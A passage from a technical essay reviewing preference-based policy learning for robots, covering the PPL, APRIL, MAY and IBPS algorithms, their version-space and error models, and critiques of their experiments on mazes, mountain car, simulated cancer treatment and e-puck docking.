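The same argument is well known from LeadingOnes, a test problem for evolutionary algorithms in which a string of bits scores one point for each 1 before the first 0. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) derives the probability of an improvement in the same way. For an algorithm that keeps one string and mutates it, *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives an average of about n²(e − 1)/2 mutations to solve a string of n bits. For 100 bits this is roughly 8,600, while adding up the 1/(eN) bound over all the steps gives an upper limit of about 27,000. These figures count candidate policies, and the user sees only a few of those. The bound shows that the search will eventually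 succeed, but it doesn't support the claim that a few dozen comparisons are enough.

The 2011 proof also uses an easier river than usual, in which every move succeeds. In the original problem, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes it, the swimmer faces a current, and a move to the right succeeds only 35% of the time from most states. With the current, the same policy would reach different states in different runs, and a user could prefer a worse policy because of a lucky run.

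### Is the exploration weight small enough?

The second step compares the improved run only with archived ones. The search may also propose a run that is new but worse. Akrour and colleagues deal with this case by noting that the improved run still wins if α is sufficiently small. In the example with runs that reached states 2, 5 and 6, the scores are as follows:

| State the run reaches | Learned utility | Diversity | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 4 |
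|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.41 | −0.07 | −1.30 |
| 6 (incumbent) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 2 | −0.77 | 1.23 | −1.09 |

With α = 1, the program correctly chooses the run that reaches state 7. With α = 4, it chooses the run that turns back immediately, because no demonstration has been that short. The switch happens at α = 2.6. A random variation is also more likely to produce this bad run (probability 0.1) than one that gets past state 6 (probability 0.059).

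The algorithm has no rule that keeps α below such a threshold. Each success multiplies α by c but raises the incumbent's learned utility by only 1, so a long enough series of successes will make the weight too large. Akrour and colleagues plot the average weight in their grid experiment, a two-dimensional version of RiverSwim, on an axis that runs from 2 to 8. The threshold is different in every problem, so the plot doesn't prove that the weight was too large, but it does show that the weight wasn't negligible.

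In RiverSwim, a large weight only causes a delay. Once the user has seen the run that turns back immediately, its diversity falls to −1 and its learned utility is lower than the incumbent's, so it can never again beat a run that gets farther. There are only N behaviors, so the program makes fewer than N such mistakes. The proof's conclusion therefore holds without the condition on α, but this argument doesn't carry over to robots, because a network with 121 adjustable weights can produce far too many behaviors for the user to rule out one at a time.

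### The grid: exploration alone is faster

Akrour and colleagues ran the three experiments with simulated users and averaged the results over 41 runs. They compared PPL with two main alternatives. "Expert-Only" had no learned utility, so the evolution strategy relied on the user's judgments alone. Novelty search, a method by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignored the user's preferences and always demonstrated the candidate that differed most from its nearest neighbors in the archive.

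The first task used a four-by-four grid. The robot started in the lower left corner and had 16 moves to reach the upper right corner and stay there. A policy assigned one of four directions to each cell, which gives about 4.3 billion policies, but the behavioral representation reduced them to 6,334 distinguishable behaviors. These were few enough to score individually, so the experiment tested the scoring rule without the evolution strategy.

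Novelty search found its first optimal policy at about the 20th demonstration, and PPL at about the 30th. Novelty search, which does not use the user's preferences, would therefore have been better for a user who needed only one good policy. PPL then used what it had learned to find more, averaging about 25 optimal policies in the first 100 demonstrations, compared with two for novelty search. The diversity bonus was important to PPL's performance on this task.

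### The maze: 39 demonstrations instead of 140

In the second experiment, a robot had to cross a maze within 2,000 time steps. A robot given the route would have needed about 1,000. The robot's infrared sensors had a range of 6 centimeters in an arena of 6.4 square meters, so its readings were the same everywhere away from the walls.

The simulated user preferred the run that came closer to the goal or, if both runs reached it, the one that got there sooner. It declared a tie if the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. This rule does not always help in a maze, where the route to the goal can first lead away from it. Delarboulas and colleagues had warned that a robot guided by straight-line distance to its target gets trapped in many dead ends.

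Akrour and colleagues report that PPL reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. Expert-Only needed 140, 3.6 times as many. The comparison is fair for the user's time but not for the robot's, because the robot also had to run all the policies that the program discarded. Each of the 39 demonstrations also had a place in a full ranking, which contains more information than one answer of "better" or "worse".

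Novelty search, the fastest method in the grid, did worse than Expert-Only in the maze. A network with 121 weights can produce a huge number of behaviors unrelated to reaching the goal, so searching for new behavior without guidance takes too long. The results on the two tasks suggest that the user's answers become more valuable as the number of possible behaviors grows.

In the maze, a utility fitted to the network weights saved the user no effort. To compare it with the utility fitted to the histograms, Akrour and colleagues switched off the diversity bonus in both versions, so that only the quality of the utility mattered. This comparison is the best evidence in the 2011 work for judging behavior in one space and searching for policies in another, although it comes from one task and one kind of network.

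The entropy-based start, by contrast, helped little. A version of PPL that began with two random policies did worse for the first few demonstrations and then caught up.

### Two robots exploring together

The third task was closer to the swarm setting that motivated the project. Two robots with the same policy started from different random positions and had to explore an arena together. The simulated user counted the tiles that either robot visited while the two were less than 100 units apart, and preferred the run with the higher count. Most policies make the robots wander separately, so they are rarely close enough for a tile to count.

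The robots also had no sensor that recognized another robot. A nearby robot looks much like a wall to an infrared sensor. The learned utility couldn't directly reward being near the other robot because no sensorimotor state corresponded to it.

PPL still needed only about a tenth as many demonstrations as Expert-Only, the largest reduction in the three experiments. Novelty search was slightly but significantly worse than Expert-Only. The entropy-based start again made little difference after the first few demonstrations, and may have done some harm toward the end. In her 2013 talk, Sebag reported that a utility fitted to network weights was inefficient on this task too.

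The result is surprising given how little the robots could sense. Akrour and colleagues don't analyze which states received high weights or what the successful robots did, so it is unclear whether PPL found a way for the robots to coordinate or a route, such as following the walls, that happened to keep them close together. Because the starting positions were random, a demonstration may also look good only because the robots began near each other. In general, Akrour and colleagues suggest ignoring the states that a robot visits in the first part of a run, to reduce the influence of where it starts.

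### Limits of the representation

Akrour and colleagues say PPL's main limitation is how fast the number of sensorimotor states grows. Halving ε multiplies the number of states by about 2 to the power of b′, where b′ is the number of independent ways in which the readings vary. That means eight times as many states if the ten readings vary in only three independent ways, and about a thousand times as many if all ten vary independently. The robots in the experiments stayed below 1,000 states with ε = 0.45, but that tolerance is coarse, and a camera would produce far more varied readings than eight infrared sensors.

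More states also mean more weights to learn from the same few rankings. The group proposed dividing the space of readings unevenly, with small regions where fine distinctions matter and large ones elsewhere. They also wanted to adjust how long the program searches before asking the user again. In 2011 they set this by hand, at ten rounds for the maze and five for the two robots.

Another limitation of PPL is that it assumes a ranking reflects the whole run, but a user may like a run because of one short part of it. Suppose a user prefers one run to another only because the robot faces a docking port for 20 of its 2,000 time steps. The corresponding state makes up only 1% of that run's histogram. The two runs differ in hundreds of states, and the program spreads the credit over all of them in proportion to the size of the difference, so most of it goes to states the user didn't care about.

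The group suggested, and suggested again in 2012, treating this as multiple-instance learning, in which a program gets one label for a collection of items and has to work out which items are responsible for it. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) developed such a method in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Each run is a collection of time steps labelled with its total return, and the program infers how much each step contributed. Their models also take into account what happened earlier in the run, which a histogram can't do. However, they learn from a score for each run, whereas PPL was meant for users who can only say which of two runs is better.

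## 2012: APRIL and the active choice of the next demonstration

PPL needed a diversity bonus to make the robot explore, because its fitted utility gave unseen sensorimotor states a weight of zero. APRIL (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), which Akrour and colleagues presented at the same conference a year later, has no such bonus. It considers all the utilities that fit the user's answers, and some give an unseen state a high weight.

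The robot still turns its log into a list u of the fractions of time spent in each state. In APRIL, each time step counts toward only one state, so the fractions add up to 1. The user says only whether the new run is better than the incumbent.

### The version space

A ranking support vector machine returns one w, but many others fit the same answers. The version space is the set of every w that fits them. If we fix the length of w at 1, each w is a point on a sphere, which is a circle when two numbers describe a behavior.

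Suppose the program records only how much of the time a robot faces another robot's lights and how much it scrapes along a wall. The three runs from the first section become A = (0.1, 0.3), B = (0.5, 0.1) and C = (0.1, 0). Each possible w is a direction on the circle. At 0° the user likes facing lights and doesn't care about walls. At −90° they dislike scraping walls and don't care about lights, and at 90° they like scraping walls and don't care about lights.

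The user prefers B to A, so w·(B − A) must be positive. This means w lies within 90° of B − A = (0.4, −0.2), which points to −27°, so the version space is now the half circle from −117° to 63°. If the program shows C next, comparing it with B cuts this arc at −76°. C beats B only below the cut, on 41 of the arc's 180 degrees. If all directions on the arc are equally probable, C has a 23% chance of winning.

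With more states, each answer cuts the sphere with a plane through its center. Akrour and colleagues expect real users to make mistakes, but they assume that the version space never becomes empty, because there are many more states than answers. A mistake can still remove the correct w from the version space. For example, a user at −27° prefers B to C. If they choose C by mistake, the remaining arc doesn't contain −27°.

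Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, had already used a version space to justify their method for choosing which items to ask a person to label. If the aim is to learn w, the ideal question cuts the version space in half. The expected utility of selection (EUS) can favor a less even cut. For example, a fourth run, D = (0.3, 0), would beat B on 30% of the arc, a more even split than C gives. But C has the higher EUS, 0.288 against 0.285, because it wins by more when it beats B, even though it does so less often.

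### Two support vector machines for every candidate

For a new run u and the incumbent u\*, the exact criterion is

EUS(u) = P(u wins) × (w̄⁺·u) + P(u loses) × (w̄⁻·u\*).

Here w̄⁺ is the average of all the w under which u wins, and w̄⁻ is the average of those under which it loses. Because the score is a weighted sum, averaging w first and then scoring the run gives the same result as scoring it under every w and averaging the scores. The program therefore needs only two average vectors and two probabilities. On a circle these are easy to calculate, but with many states the regions are too complicated, so APRIL estimates all four quantities:

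1. The program runs a candidate policy and records u.
2. It adds the imaginary answer "u beats u\*" to the user's real answers and fits a ranking support vector machine. The result is a weight vector w⁺ and the value F⁺ of the objective that the machine minimized.
3. It fits a second machine with the opposite answer, which gives w⁻ and F⁻.
4. The run's score is (w⁺·u)/F⁺ + (w⁻·u\*)/F⁻.
5. The policy's score is the average over several runs.

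The vectors w⁺ and w⁻ stand in for the two averages. The factors 1/F⁺ and 1/F⁻ stand in for the probabilities, because a high objective value means a narrow margin, which suggests a small region. For run C, the quantities are as follows:

| | C wins | B remains the best |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the arc | −117° to −76° | −76° to 63° |
| Exact probability | 23% | 77% |
| Middle of that part | −96° | −6° |
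| Fitted vector | (−0.83, −6.67), at −97° | (2.5, 0), at 0° |
| Objective value F | 22.6 | 3.1 |
| Weight 1/F | 0.044 | 0.320 |

Fitting two machines for each candidate has a precedent in classification. Chianei's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo illustrates two selection rules, MaxMin Margin and Ratio Margin, that fit one machine for each label an item might receive. Those rules use only the two margins, whereas APRIL also multiplies by the utility of the run that the user would keep.

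The robot then demonstrates the policy with the highest average score. In a noisy environment, the user sees a new run, which may differ from the runs the program scored. Akrour and colleagues later pointed out that this difference can make a promising question uninformative.

### Why an unseen state now has value

Adding a fourth state that neither run visited to the earlier example gives A = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and B = (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0). The numbers are the fractions of the run spent in the open, along a wall, facing the lights and in the new state. Run E = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) is the same as B, except that 30% of the run is spent in the new state rather than facing the lights.

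The single fitted w is (−0.83, −0.83, 1.67, 0). Under it, E scores 0.5 less than B because E replaces the time near the lights with time in the new state, which adds nothing to the score.

If the program assumes that the user prefers E to B, the fit becomes w⁺ = (−2.08, −2.08, 0.42, 3.75). The new state gets the highest weight because it is the only state that E has more of than B. If the program assumes that the user prefers B, the new state gets a weight of −1.25. In that case the program scores B, the run the user would keep, so the negative weight does not count against E.

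Unlike PPL's diversity bonus, the value APRIL gives a new state also depends on the user's earlier answers. Suppose the robot reached the same new state but spent 30% of the run along the wall and never faced the lights. A win for that run would be harder to reconcile with the user's preference for B over A, so F⁺ would rise from 11.5 to 16.4 and the weight of a win would fall by 30%.

### What the approximations cost

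The first approximation replaces the average w with the fitted one. *Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) shows that a support vector machine finds the center of the largest ball that fits inside the version space, but only if all its training vectors have the same length. In APRIL the training vectors are differences between two runs, so their lengths vary. In the example, B − A has length 0.45 and B − C has 0.41. This difference is enough to put w⁻ at 0°, although the middle of its arc is at −6°.

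Even with equal lengths, the center of the largest ball can be far from the average. Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2000) say in *Robust Bayes Point Machines* that this is a problem when the version space is long or irregular. In a long, thin region, the largest ball touches the two near sides regardless of where the far ends are. In their 2001 experiments, Herbrich and colleagues estimated the average directly by bouncing a simulated billiard ball around the version space. This consistently classified new examples better than a support vector machine when both fitted the training data without errors. With many random examples per weight, the theoretical error rates are 0.44/ζ for the average and 0.50/ζ for the support vector machine, where ζ is the number of examples per weight. The difference is modest, but these rates don't apply to APRIL, which has far fewer answers than weights.

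The second approximation replaces each probability with 1/F. If no pair needs slack, F is half the squared length of w and the margin m is 1 divided by the length of w, so 1/F = 2m². In the example, this would give C a 12% chance of winning, about half the true figure. However, the formula also uses w⁺ and w⁻ at their full lengths, each equal to 1/m. This cancels one factor of m, so each case effectively counts in proportion to its margin. C's share is then 27%, close to the exact 23%. The margin still measures only width, so a long region and a short one can have the same margin but very different probabilities.

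As long as the scores are positive, the approximate criterion favors runs that differ from the incumbent, a side effect that Akrour and colleagues don't discuss. Unlike probabilities, the two weights don't add up to 1. Runs C and D have almost the same exact EUS, 0.288 and 0.285, but the approximate criterion gives C 0.40 and D only 0.21. D resembles B more than C does, so w has to be longer to put a gap of 1 between D and B, and F is higher whichever run wins. PPL's bonus had a similar effect, but here the preference comes from the formula itself.

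With this approximation, the program only has to fit two support vector machines to score a run, but Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the guarantees of exact EUS. They left the quality of the approximation and the convergence of the algorithm to later work. A year later, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag replaced the approximation with an average over 50,000 sampled weight vectors, on a task with only 16 states.

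### A test on 1,000 fixed candidates

Akrour and colleagues first tested the criterion without any robot or policy search. They drew a simulated user's true weights w as a random direction in a space of 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions, and drew 1,000 candidates, each with coordinates whose absolute values summed to 1. The program repeatedly picked the candidate with the highest approximate EUS, and the simulated user compared it with the incumbent. They measured success by the incumbent's true utility, averaged over 101 runs.

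The APRIL paper compared the criterion with three alternatives. One estimated EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors, another picked candidates at random, and the third picked the candidate with the largest single coordinate among those not yet shown.

The approximate criterion did nearly as well as the sampled one, but it got gradually worse as the dimension rose, and random choice caught up. The largest-coordinate rule was surprisingly good in the first few comparisons, especially with 10 dimensions, but did worse in spaces with more dimensions.

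The largest-coordinate rule succeeds because of the geometry of the candidates. A weighted sum over them is highest at a corner, where one coordinate is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. In 10 dimensions there are only 20 corners, and the largest coordinate among 1,000 random candidates is typically about 0.65, so the rule tries points fairly near the corners one after another. With 100 dimensions, the number of corners rises to 200 and the largest coordinate typically falls to about 0.11.

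Random choice improves relative to the other rules mostly because the others get worse. The user always keeps the better of two candidates, so after 20 random candidates the user has kept the best of the 20. If utilities are roughly normally distributed, its utility is about 58% of that of the best candidate among the 1,000, whatever the dimension. A program that learns w needs more answers in a larger space. Herbrich and colleagues show that a support vector machine's solution is always a combination of its training vectors, which here are the differences between the candidates the user has compared. Twenty answers can therefore cover every direction of a 10-dimensional space, but at most 20 of the 100 directions of a 100-dimensional one. If those 20 directions were unrelated to the user's tastes, the fitted w would typically have a correlation of at most 0.45 with the true one.

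The Paris group adds two further reasons. As the dimension grows, the center of the largest ball approximates the average less well, and so does an estimate from a fixed 10,000 samples. The second reason also weakens the test, because sampling is the reference method and becomes less accurate in the same cases where the ball-center approximation is most doubtful. Close agreement in 100 dimensions could mean that neither is close to exact EUS.

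The test also leaves out an obvious competitor, a program that fits w to the user's answers and always shows the candidate with the highest score. Such a program would learn from the answers without choosing its questions actively, so beating it would have shown the value of EUS. The two methods that were tested against, random choice and the largest-coordinate rule, use the answers only to decide which candidate to keep. Beating them shows only that learning from the answers and selecting by EUS together do better than doing neither.

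### Mountain car

The experiments with policies used two standard simulated tasks, with results averaged over 101 runs for each. In mountain car, a car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive straight up the slope, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The policy was a 37-weight neural network that took in the car's position and speed and chose whether to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. The simulated user preferred the run that reached the top sooner. If neither run reached it within 1,000 time steps, the user preferred the one that had come closer at any point.

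The main baseline for APRIL was Abbeel and Ng's version of inverse reinforcement learning. This method looks for a reward under which the expert's demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far, solves the resulting reinforcement-learning problem, and repeats. It found an optimal policy after 7 iterations on average, and APRIL reached the same performance after 15 comparisons.

These two numbers measure different things. Inverse reinforcement learning needs one expert demonstration from the user, and its 7 iterations after that require only computation. APRIL needs 15 answers of "better" or "worse", which are clearly easier to provide than a demonstration for someone who can't drive the car up the hill.

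Akrour and colleagues blame the slower result for inverse reinforcement learning on the features. A run stops when the car reaches the top, so the top never appears in the description of a run, and the right reward would have to penalize every other state. APRIL has a related problem because time fractions do not record how long a run lasted. Two runs with the same fractions get the same score even if one takes twice as long, although the user cares only about duration once both reach the top. APRIL can only learn which fractions tend to go with an early arrival. Its success shows that a utility can misdescribe the user's wishes and still lead to a good policy.

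### Simulated cancer treatment

In the second task, a policy chooses a patient's drug dose every month for a year. Two numbers describe the patient: tumor size (initially 1.3) and toxicity (initially 0). Each tends to make the other grow. A full dose shrinks the tumor by 0.6 a month and adds 0.6 to the toxicity, and a zero dose does the reverse. While there is a tumor, the dose can lower one number only by raising the other as much. Once the tumor is gone, the dose no longer affects it, so the policy can lower the toxicity with small doses. The patient can die during treatment.

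The setting came from earlier work on preference-based policy iteration, a method that ranks the actions available in each state. Akrour and colleagues made it harder by letting the dose take any value between 0 and 1 instead of one of four, and treating for 12 months instead of 6. They also added random noise to tumor size and toxicity each month, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.2. The policy network had 397 weights. APRIL scored each candidate policy by its average over 11 runs, which means 22 support vector machines per policy. The simulated user preferred the run that ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity.

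Inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy at its second iteration, and APRIL again caught up after 15 comparisons. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the task was easy for inverse reinforcement learning because the patient has no tumor and no toxicity for much of the expert's run. The method gives that state the highest weight, then searches for policies that reach it quickly.

The simulated user judges every run correctly, but the noise makes these answers less reliable as judgments of the policy. At the highest noise level, twelve months of noise produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 in each number, more than half the initial tumor size, so a mediocre policy can produce an excellent run by luck. Because the incumbent is that single run, a better policy might need similar luck before the user prefers it.

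### The comparison that is missing

The other method compared in both tasks was CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that uses its successful trials to learn which directions to vary the weights in. It had no learned utility and relied only on the user's judgments. In mountain car, it never matched the other two methods. In the cancer task, it stayed far from the target without noise, and with more noise its results were too poor to fit on the plot.

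CMA-ES had little chance with so few demonstrations. With its usual default settings, it evaluates 14 candidates before its first update in mountain car, which has 37 weights, and 21 in the cancer task, which has 397. Fifteen demonstrations are barely enough for one update in mountain car and not enough for any in the cancer task. The result confirms the 2011 maze experiment's finding that a program saves the user effort if it can discard policies using a learned utility. It doesn't show how the program should choose among the remaining policies.

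To isolate the effect of the active choice, the group would have had to keep APRIL's behavior space, fitted utility and policy search, and change only the rule for choosing the next demonstration. The most useful alternatives would have been PPL's weighted sum of utility and diversity, the policy with the highest fitted utility, and a random policy. The experiments on the two control tasks include none of these. The 2011 results can't replace this comparison, because both the tasks and the form of the user's answers were different.

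In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues nevertheless credit APRIL's active selection with reducing the number of demonstrations. This is plausible, since the rule for choosing the next item made a large difference in Brochu and colleagues' earlier image experiments. But the 2012 control results don't rule out that the whole reduction came from the fitted utility and the search behind it.

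The results are stronger evidence that few comparisons can be enough. Fifteen answers produced policies as good as those from an expert's demonstration, on two tasks whose full state is two numbers. In both tasks, the simulated user ranked any two runs correctly, however small the difference, and the ranking support vector machine relied on this. Akrour and colleagues raised the penalty C for violating an answer from 1 in PPL to 100, so the program would distort its utility function considerably before disregarding an answer.

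Real users are less reliable, and the 2014 paper gives the length of APRIL's demonstrations as a likely source of wrong answers. Akrour and colleagues had already found, when they tried APRIL on a robot, that they could not ignore errors in the user's preferences.

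## 2013: learning from a user who makes mistakes

Users are most likely to give wrong answers near the start and end of training. At first, the robot does nothing useful, so the user has to choose between two bad runs and may not care which is worse. Later, both runs are good and the difference is hard to see. A real robot also rarely moves the same way twice, so it can't replay the incumbent to refresh the user's memory.

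Two workshop papers from 2013 address this problem. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* presents the MAY algorithm, and *Interactive Robot Education* presents Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS). Both use the same model of user errors. MAY also lets the user answer that neither run is better. The IBPS paper adds a mathematical guarantee and studies what happens when the robot's estimate of the user's reliability is wrong.

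### Errors on close comparisons

Let z be the true difference in utility between two runs, w·u − w·u′, where w has length 1. The model assumes that the user makes mistakes only when this difference is smaller than a threshold δ. The probability that the user prefers u is

- 1 if z is at least δ,
- 0 if z is at most −δ,
- 1/2 + z/(2δ) in between.

Two equally good runs give 50%, and the probability rises in a straight line until the difference reaches δ.

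The program doesn't know δ, so it treats every value between 0 and a limit M as equally likely and averages over them. Take a positive z below M. If δ is smaller than z, the user is certain to answer correctly. If δ is larger, the formula for the middle range applies. The average is therefore

(1/M) · [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫ᶻᴹ (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) · [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2)·ln(M/z) ]

= 1/2 + (z/2M)·(1 + ln(M/z)).

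When z is negative, |z| replaces z inside the logarithm, and the result is below 1/2. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for the three values of M that the group later tested.

| Difference in utility | M = 1 | M = 0.5 | M = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 76% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The curve is close to the one in Brochu and colleagues' image program, where the error in the user's judgment follows a normal distribution. Akrour and colleagues preferred their version partly because M is easy to interpret as the difference in utility above which the user never errs. If a behavior is a list of time fractions that add up to 1, no two runs can differ in utility by more than √2. If M is set to half that maximum, the user can't misjudge two runs whose utilities differ by more than √2/2.

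In the MAY paper, Akrour and colleagues also count not having to tune δ as an advantage of averaging over it. But someone still has to choose M, which matters as much as the tuning parameter in the older models.

### One threshold, or a new one for every answer

The program can assume that a user has a single unknown δ, or that δ changes from one answer to the next. Assuming a single δ lets the program learn faster from a consistent user. A series of correct answers on close pairs suggests that δ is small, so the program can rely more on the next close answer. But one large mistake rules out every small δ.

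Suppose M is 1 and the user correctly answers ten questions in which the runs differ by 0.2. If w is the user's true weights, the probability of these ten answers is 26% with a single δ for all answers and 6.5% with a new δ for each. The user then makes one mistake on a pair that differs by 0.8. With a new δ for each answer, the mistake divides the probability by 93. With a single δ, it divides it by about 3,500, because the mistake is possible only if δ is above 0.8, and ten correct answers are unlikely with such a high δ. A wrong set of weights that fits all eleven answers can then easily become more probable than the true one.

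The group chose a new δ for each answer. They also wanted to allow for users who change their minds about the task, and the 2014 paper adds that several people might take turns answering.

The robot learns what the user wants, but M fixes in advance how reliable it assumes the user to be. Each new δ comes from the same range, 0 to M, whatever the user has answered before, so a user who has made no mistakes in 50 answers gets the same allowance for error on the 51st as on the first. The IBPS paper obscures this by describing the robot as gradually modelling the user's competence, and Sebag said in her 2013 talk that the robot estimates δ at every step.

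### When neither run is better

In MAY, the user can also answer that the two runs are equally good or bad. The program records this as two contradictory answers, "u is better" and "u′ is better", and multiplies their probabilities. This favors weights that give the two runs similar utilities. The product is highest, at 1/4, when the utilities are equal. With M = 1, it falls to 0.16 when they differ by 0.25 and to 0.07 when they differ by 0.5.

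That is a reasonable reading if the user thinks the runs are equally good, but Akrour and colleagues added the option for cases where both runs are useless. A user who sees one robot spin on the spot and another back into a corner may answer "neither" without comparing them, and the program will still treat the two as nearly equal in utility. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, simulated users mark two runs as equally preferable if both are equally good, but discard the question if neither run contains the behavior they want.

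Later work also gave the option its own parameter. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models an "About Equal" answer using the smallest difference a person can perceive. In MAY, M covers both errors and "neither" answers, so setting it for a user who makes many errors also means the program learns less from "neither".

### Sampling instead of fitting

Because the model allows for user errors, an answer makes some weight vectors less probable and excludes only those that contradict it by M or more. The probability of any w is proportional to the product of the probabilities, under w, of all the user's answers so far. If M shrinks to zero, each answer again cuts the version space in two, as in APRIL.

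The program can't calculate averages over this distribution exactly, so it uses samples:

1. It draws thousands of random directions w, all with length 1.
2. After each answer, it multiplies the importance of each sample by the probability of that answer under that w.
3. To score a possible run u against the incumbent u\*, it takes the larger of w·u and w·u\* for every sample and averages the results, counting each sample according to its importance.

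This average is the EUS for a user who makes no mistakes, and it takes the place of APRIL's two support vector machines.

Suppose there are only three samples, M is 1, and the user prefers u to u′. u is better by 0.5 under the first sample, better by 0.1 under the second and worse by 0.25 under the third. The user's answer has a probability of 92%, 67% and 20% under these samples, so the samples' shares of the total become 52%, 37% and 11%.

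After many answers, a few samples hold almost all of the importance and the rest contribute little. The program measures this with the effective number of samples, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. In the example, the three samples have an effective number of 2.4. In the IBPS grid experiment, which used 10,000 samples, the program drew a new set whenever the effective number fell below 2,000. It started from the most important sample and took a random walk over the sphere, visiting probable weights more often than improbable ones. The walk took 500 steps for each sample, or five million for the full set. A computer can do this quickly because no step requires running the robot.

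The number of dimensions limits this approach. Among 50,000 random directions in 16 dimensions, about 38 lie within 45 degrees of the user's true weights, but in 25 dimensions only one or two do. The 2011 system could record hundreds of sensorimotor states, and with that many dimensions, 50,000 random directions would include none near the true weights.

### Choosing questions as if the user never erred

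IBPS uses the error model to learn from answers but not to choose the next question. Akrour and colleagues justify this by calculating how much utility a user can lose through mistakes.

For two runs that differ by z, the average loss is z multiplied by the chance of an error:

z · [ 1/2 − (z/2M)·(1 + ln(M/z)) ].

As in the logistic model, the loss is small for very close pairs, but here it drops to exactly zero once z reaches M. The loss is largest at z = 0.285·M, where the user errs 18% of the time. This maximum, L, is about M/19.6. Since no single w gives a loss above L, the average loss over all possible w can't exceed L either.

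The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Mistakes can only reduce the value of the best question. The best expected posterior utility (EPU) with a fallible user is therefore no higher than the best EPU with a perfect one.
2. With a perfect user, the best EPU equals the best EUS, as Viappiani and Boutilier proved.
3. For any pair, the EUS with a fallible user is at most L below the EUS with a perfect user.

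The best EUS with a fallible user is therefore at least the best EPU minus L. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses the inequality, but the theorem and its proof give this direction.) The same steps show that the pair that looks best when the program ignores errors is, as a question, at most L worse than the best possible pair.

With M = 1/2, as in the robot trial, L is about 0.025. That is small compared with the possible range of utilities but can be large compared with the benefit of a single question, especially early on, when all the available runs are nearly worthless. The proof also assumes that the program can choose both runs freely, so it doesn't cover IBPS, which always keeps the incumbent in the pair.

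### Docking with a real robot

The group tested the method on an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. Its camera took four 52-by-39-pixel images a second. The robot had to reach a second, stationary robot with its lights on, a simplified version of docking in the Symbrion project.

Akrour and colleagues defined the robot's 16 states by hand. Fifteen of them combined one of five distances with one of three directions, based on the position of the lights in the image, and the 16th was "nothing in sight". The robot could stay still, drive forward or backward for three time steps, or turn left or right for one. A policy assigned one of these five actions to each state, so there were about 150 billion possible policies. The program also had a model of how each action changes the state, so it could calculate a good policy for any w without moving the robot.

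Each demonstration lasted 80 time steps. The user then covered the robot's front sensors to answer "better" or the back ones to answer "worse", and put the robot back at the start. In the MAY version, covering the side sensors meant "neither". The behavior description gave each time step 5% less weight than the one before, so the first 20 steps counted for about 65% of the total.

Both papers report five runs with the authors as users, apparently the same five. In all five, the robot reached the goal after five answers. That is far fewer answers than in any of the group's earlier experiments, but the task was also much easier. One of the 16 states was the goal, and the program could already get the robot from one state to another, so the user mainly had to show which state was the goal. Picking one state out of 16 takes at least four yes-or-no answers in the worst case, even with perfect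 questions. Akrour and colleagues also call the task easy, because the robot can reach the target without losing sight of it.

In one run, the user's third answer mistakenly preferred a demonstration that spent significantly less time at the goal. "Nothing in sight" then received the highest weight of all the states, and the program used these weights to choose its next policy. It had recovered one answer later. The timing isn't entirely clear, because the MAY paper also attributes a drop in average performance at the sixth step to a user error, which doesn't fit a recovery at the fourth.

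When the user prefers the worse of two runs, the mistake distorts the learned utility and makes that run the incumbent, so the user compares the next demonstration with it instead of with the better run. A poor incumbent is easy to beat, though, which may be why the robot recovered so quickly. One recovery on an easy task shows that the method can survive an error, but not how often it does.

### Do people err only on close pairs?

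The error model also fits the docking mistake poorly. The user preferred the worse of two runs that differed significantly, but the model assumes that errors occur mainly on close pairs and never when the difference exceeds M. Fatigue, a lapse of memory or a hand over the wrong sensor can cause errors on easy comparisons as well as hard ones. *B-Pref* includes simulated users who give the opposite of their intended answer with a fixed probability, however different the runs are. Adding a small probability of this kind to the Paris model would have been simple and would have made every answer possible.

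The other half of the assumption, that errors on close pairs do limited harm, has better evidence. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), an AI model that interprets images compared snapshots of a simulated cart balancing a pole. The smallest version of the model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, but mostly on pairs of similar images. A program trained on its answers scored −201, where 0 is roughly the best possible score. A program trained with the same share of errors spread randomly over all pairs scored −2,237.

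In other tests, errors on close pairs did more harm than random ones. On a task where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, Li and colleagues reversed the answers for the 30% of pairs that the program's current estimate rated as closest. The final score was 182, compared with 473 for the same number of random errors. These users were consistently wrong about the closest pairs, which made them less reliable than any user in the Paris model, where even the closest pair gets a correct answer half the time.

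The learning program in that test tried to detect and correct wrong answers, assuming that errors are random. Across all the types of error on the running task, it was the best of four methods in only 6% of cases, even though the other three did not try to detect errors. This result favors giving less weight to close answers, as the Paris group did, over trying to identify the wrong ones, provided that the model of where errors occur is roughly right.

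### A robot that doesn't always move

The MAY paper's second experiment tests randomness in the robot's movements as another source of unreliable answers. A simulated robot in a five-by-five grid had to reach a goal square. It could stay still or move in four directions, but each attempted move failed half the time. Each run lasted 300 time steps. The simulated user preferred the run that reached the goal sooner or, if neither reached it, the one that came closer.

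This user judged every run correctly by that rule, but the answer could depend on luck, as in the cancer task. A route of four squares takes eight time steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

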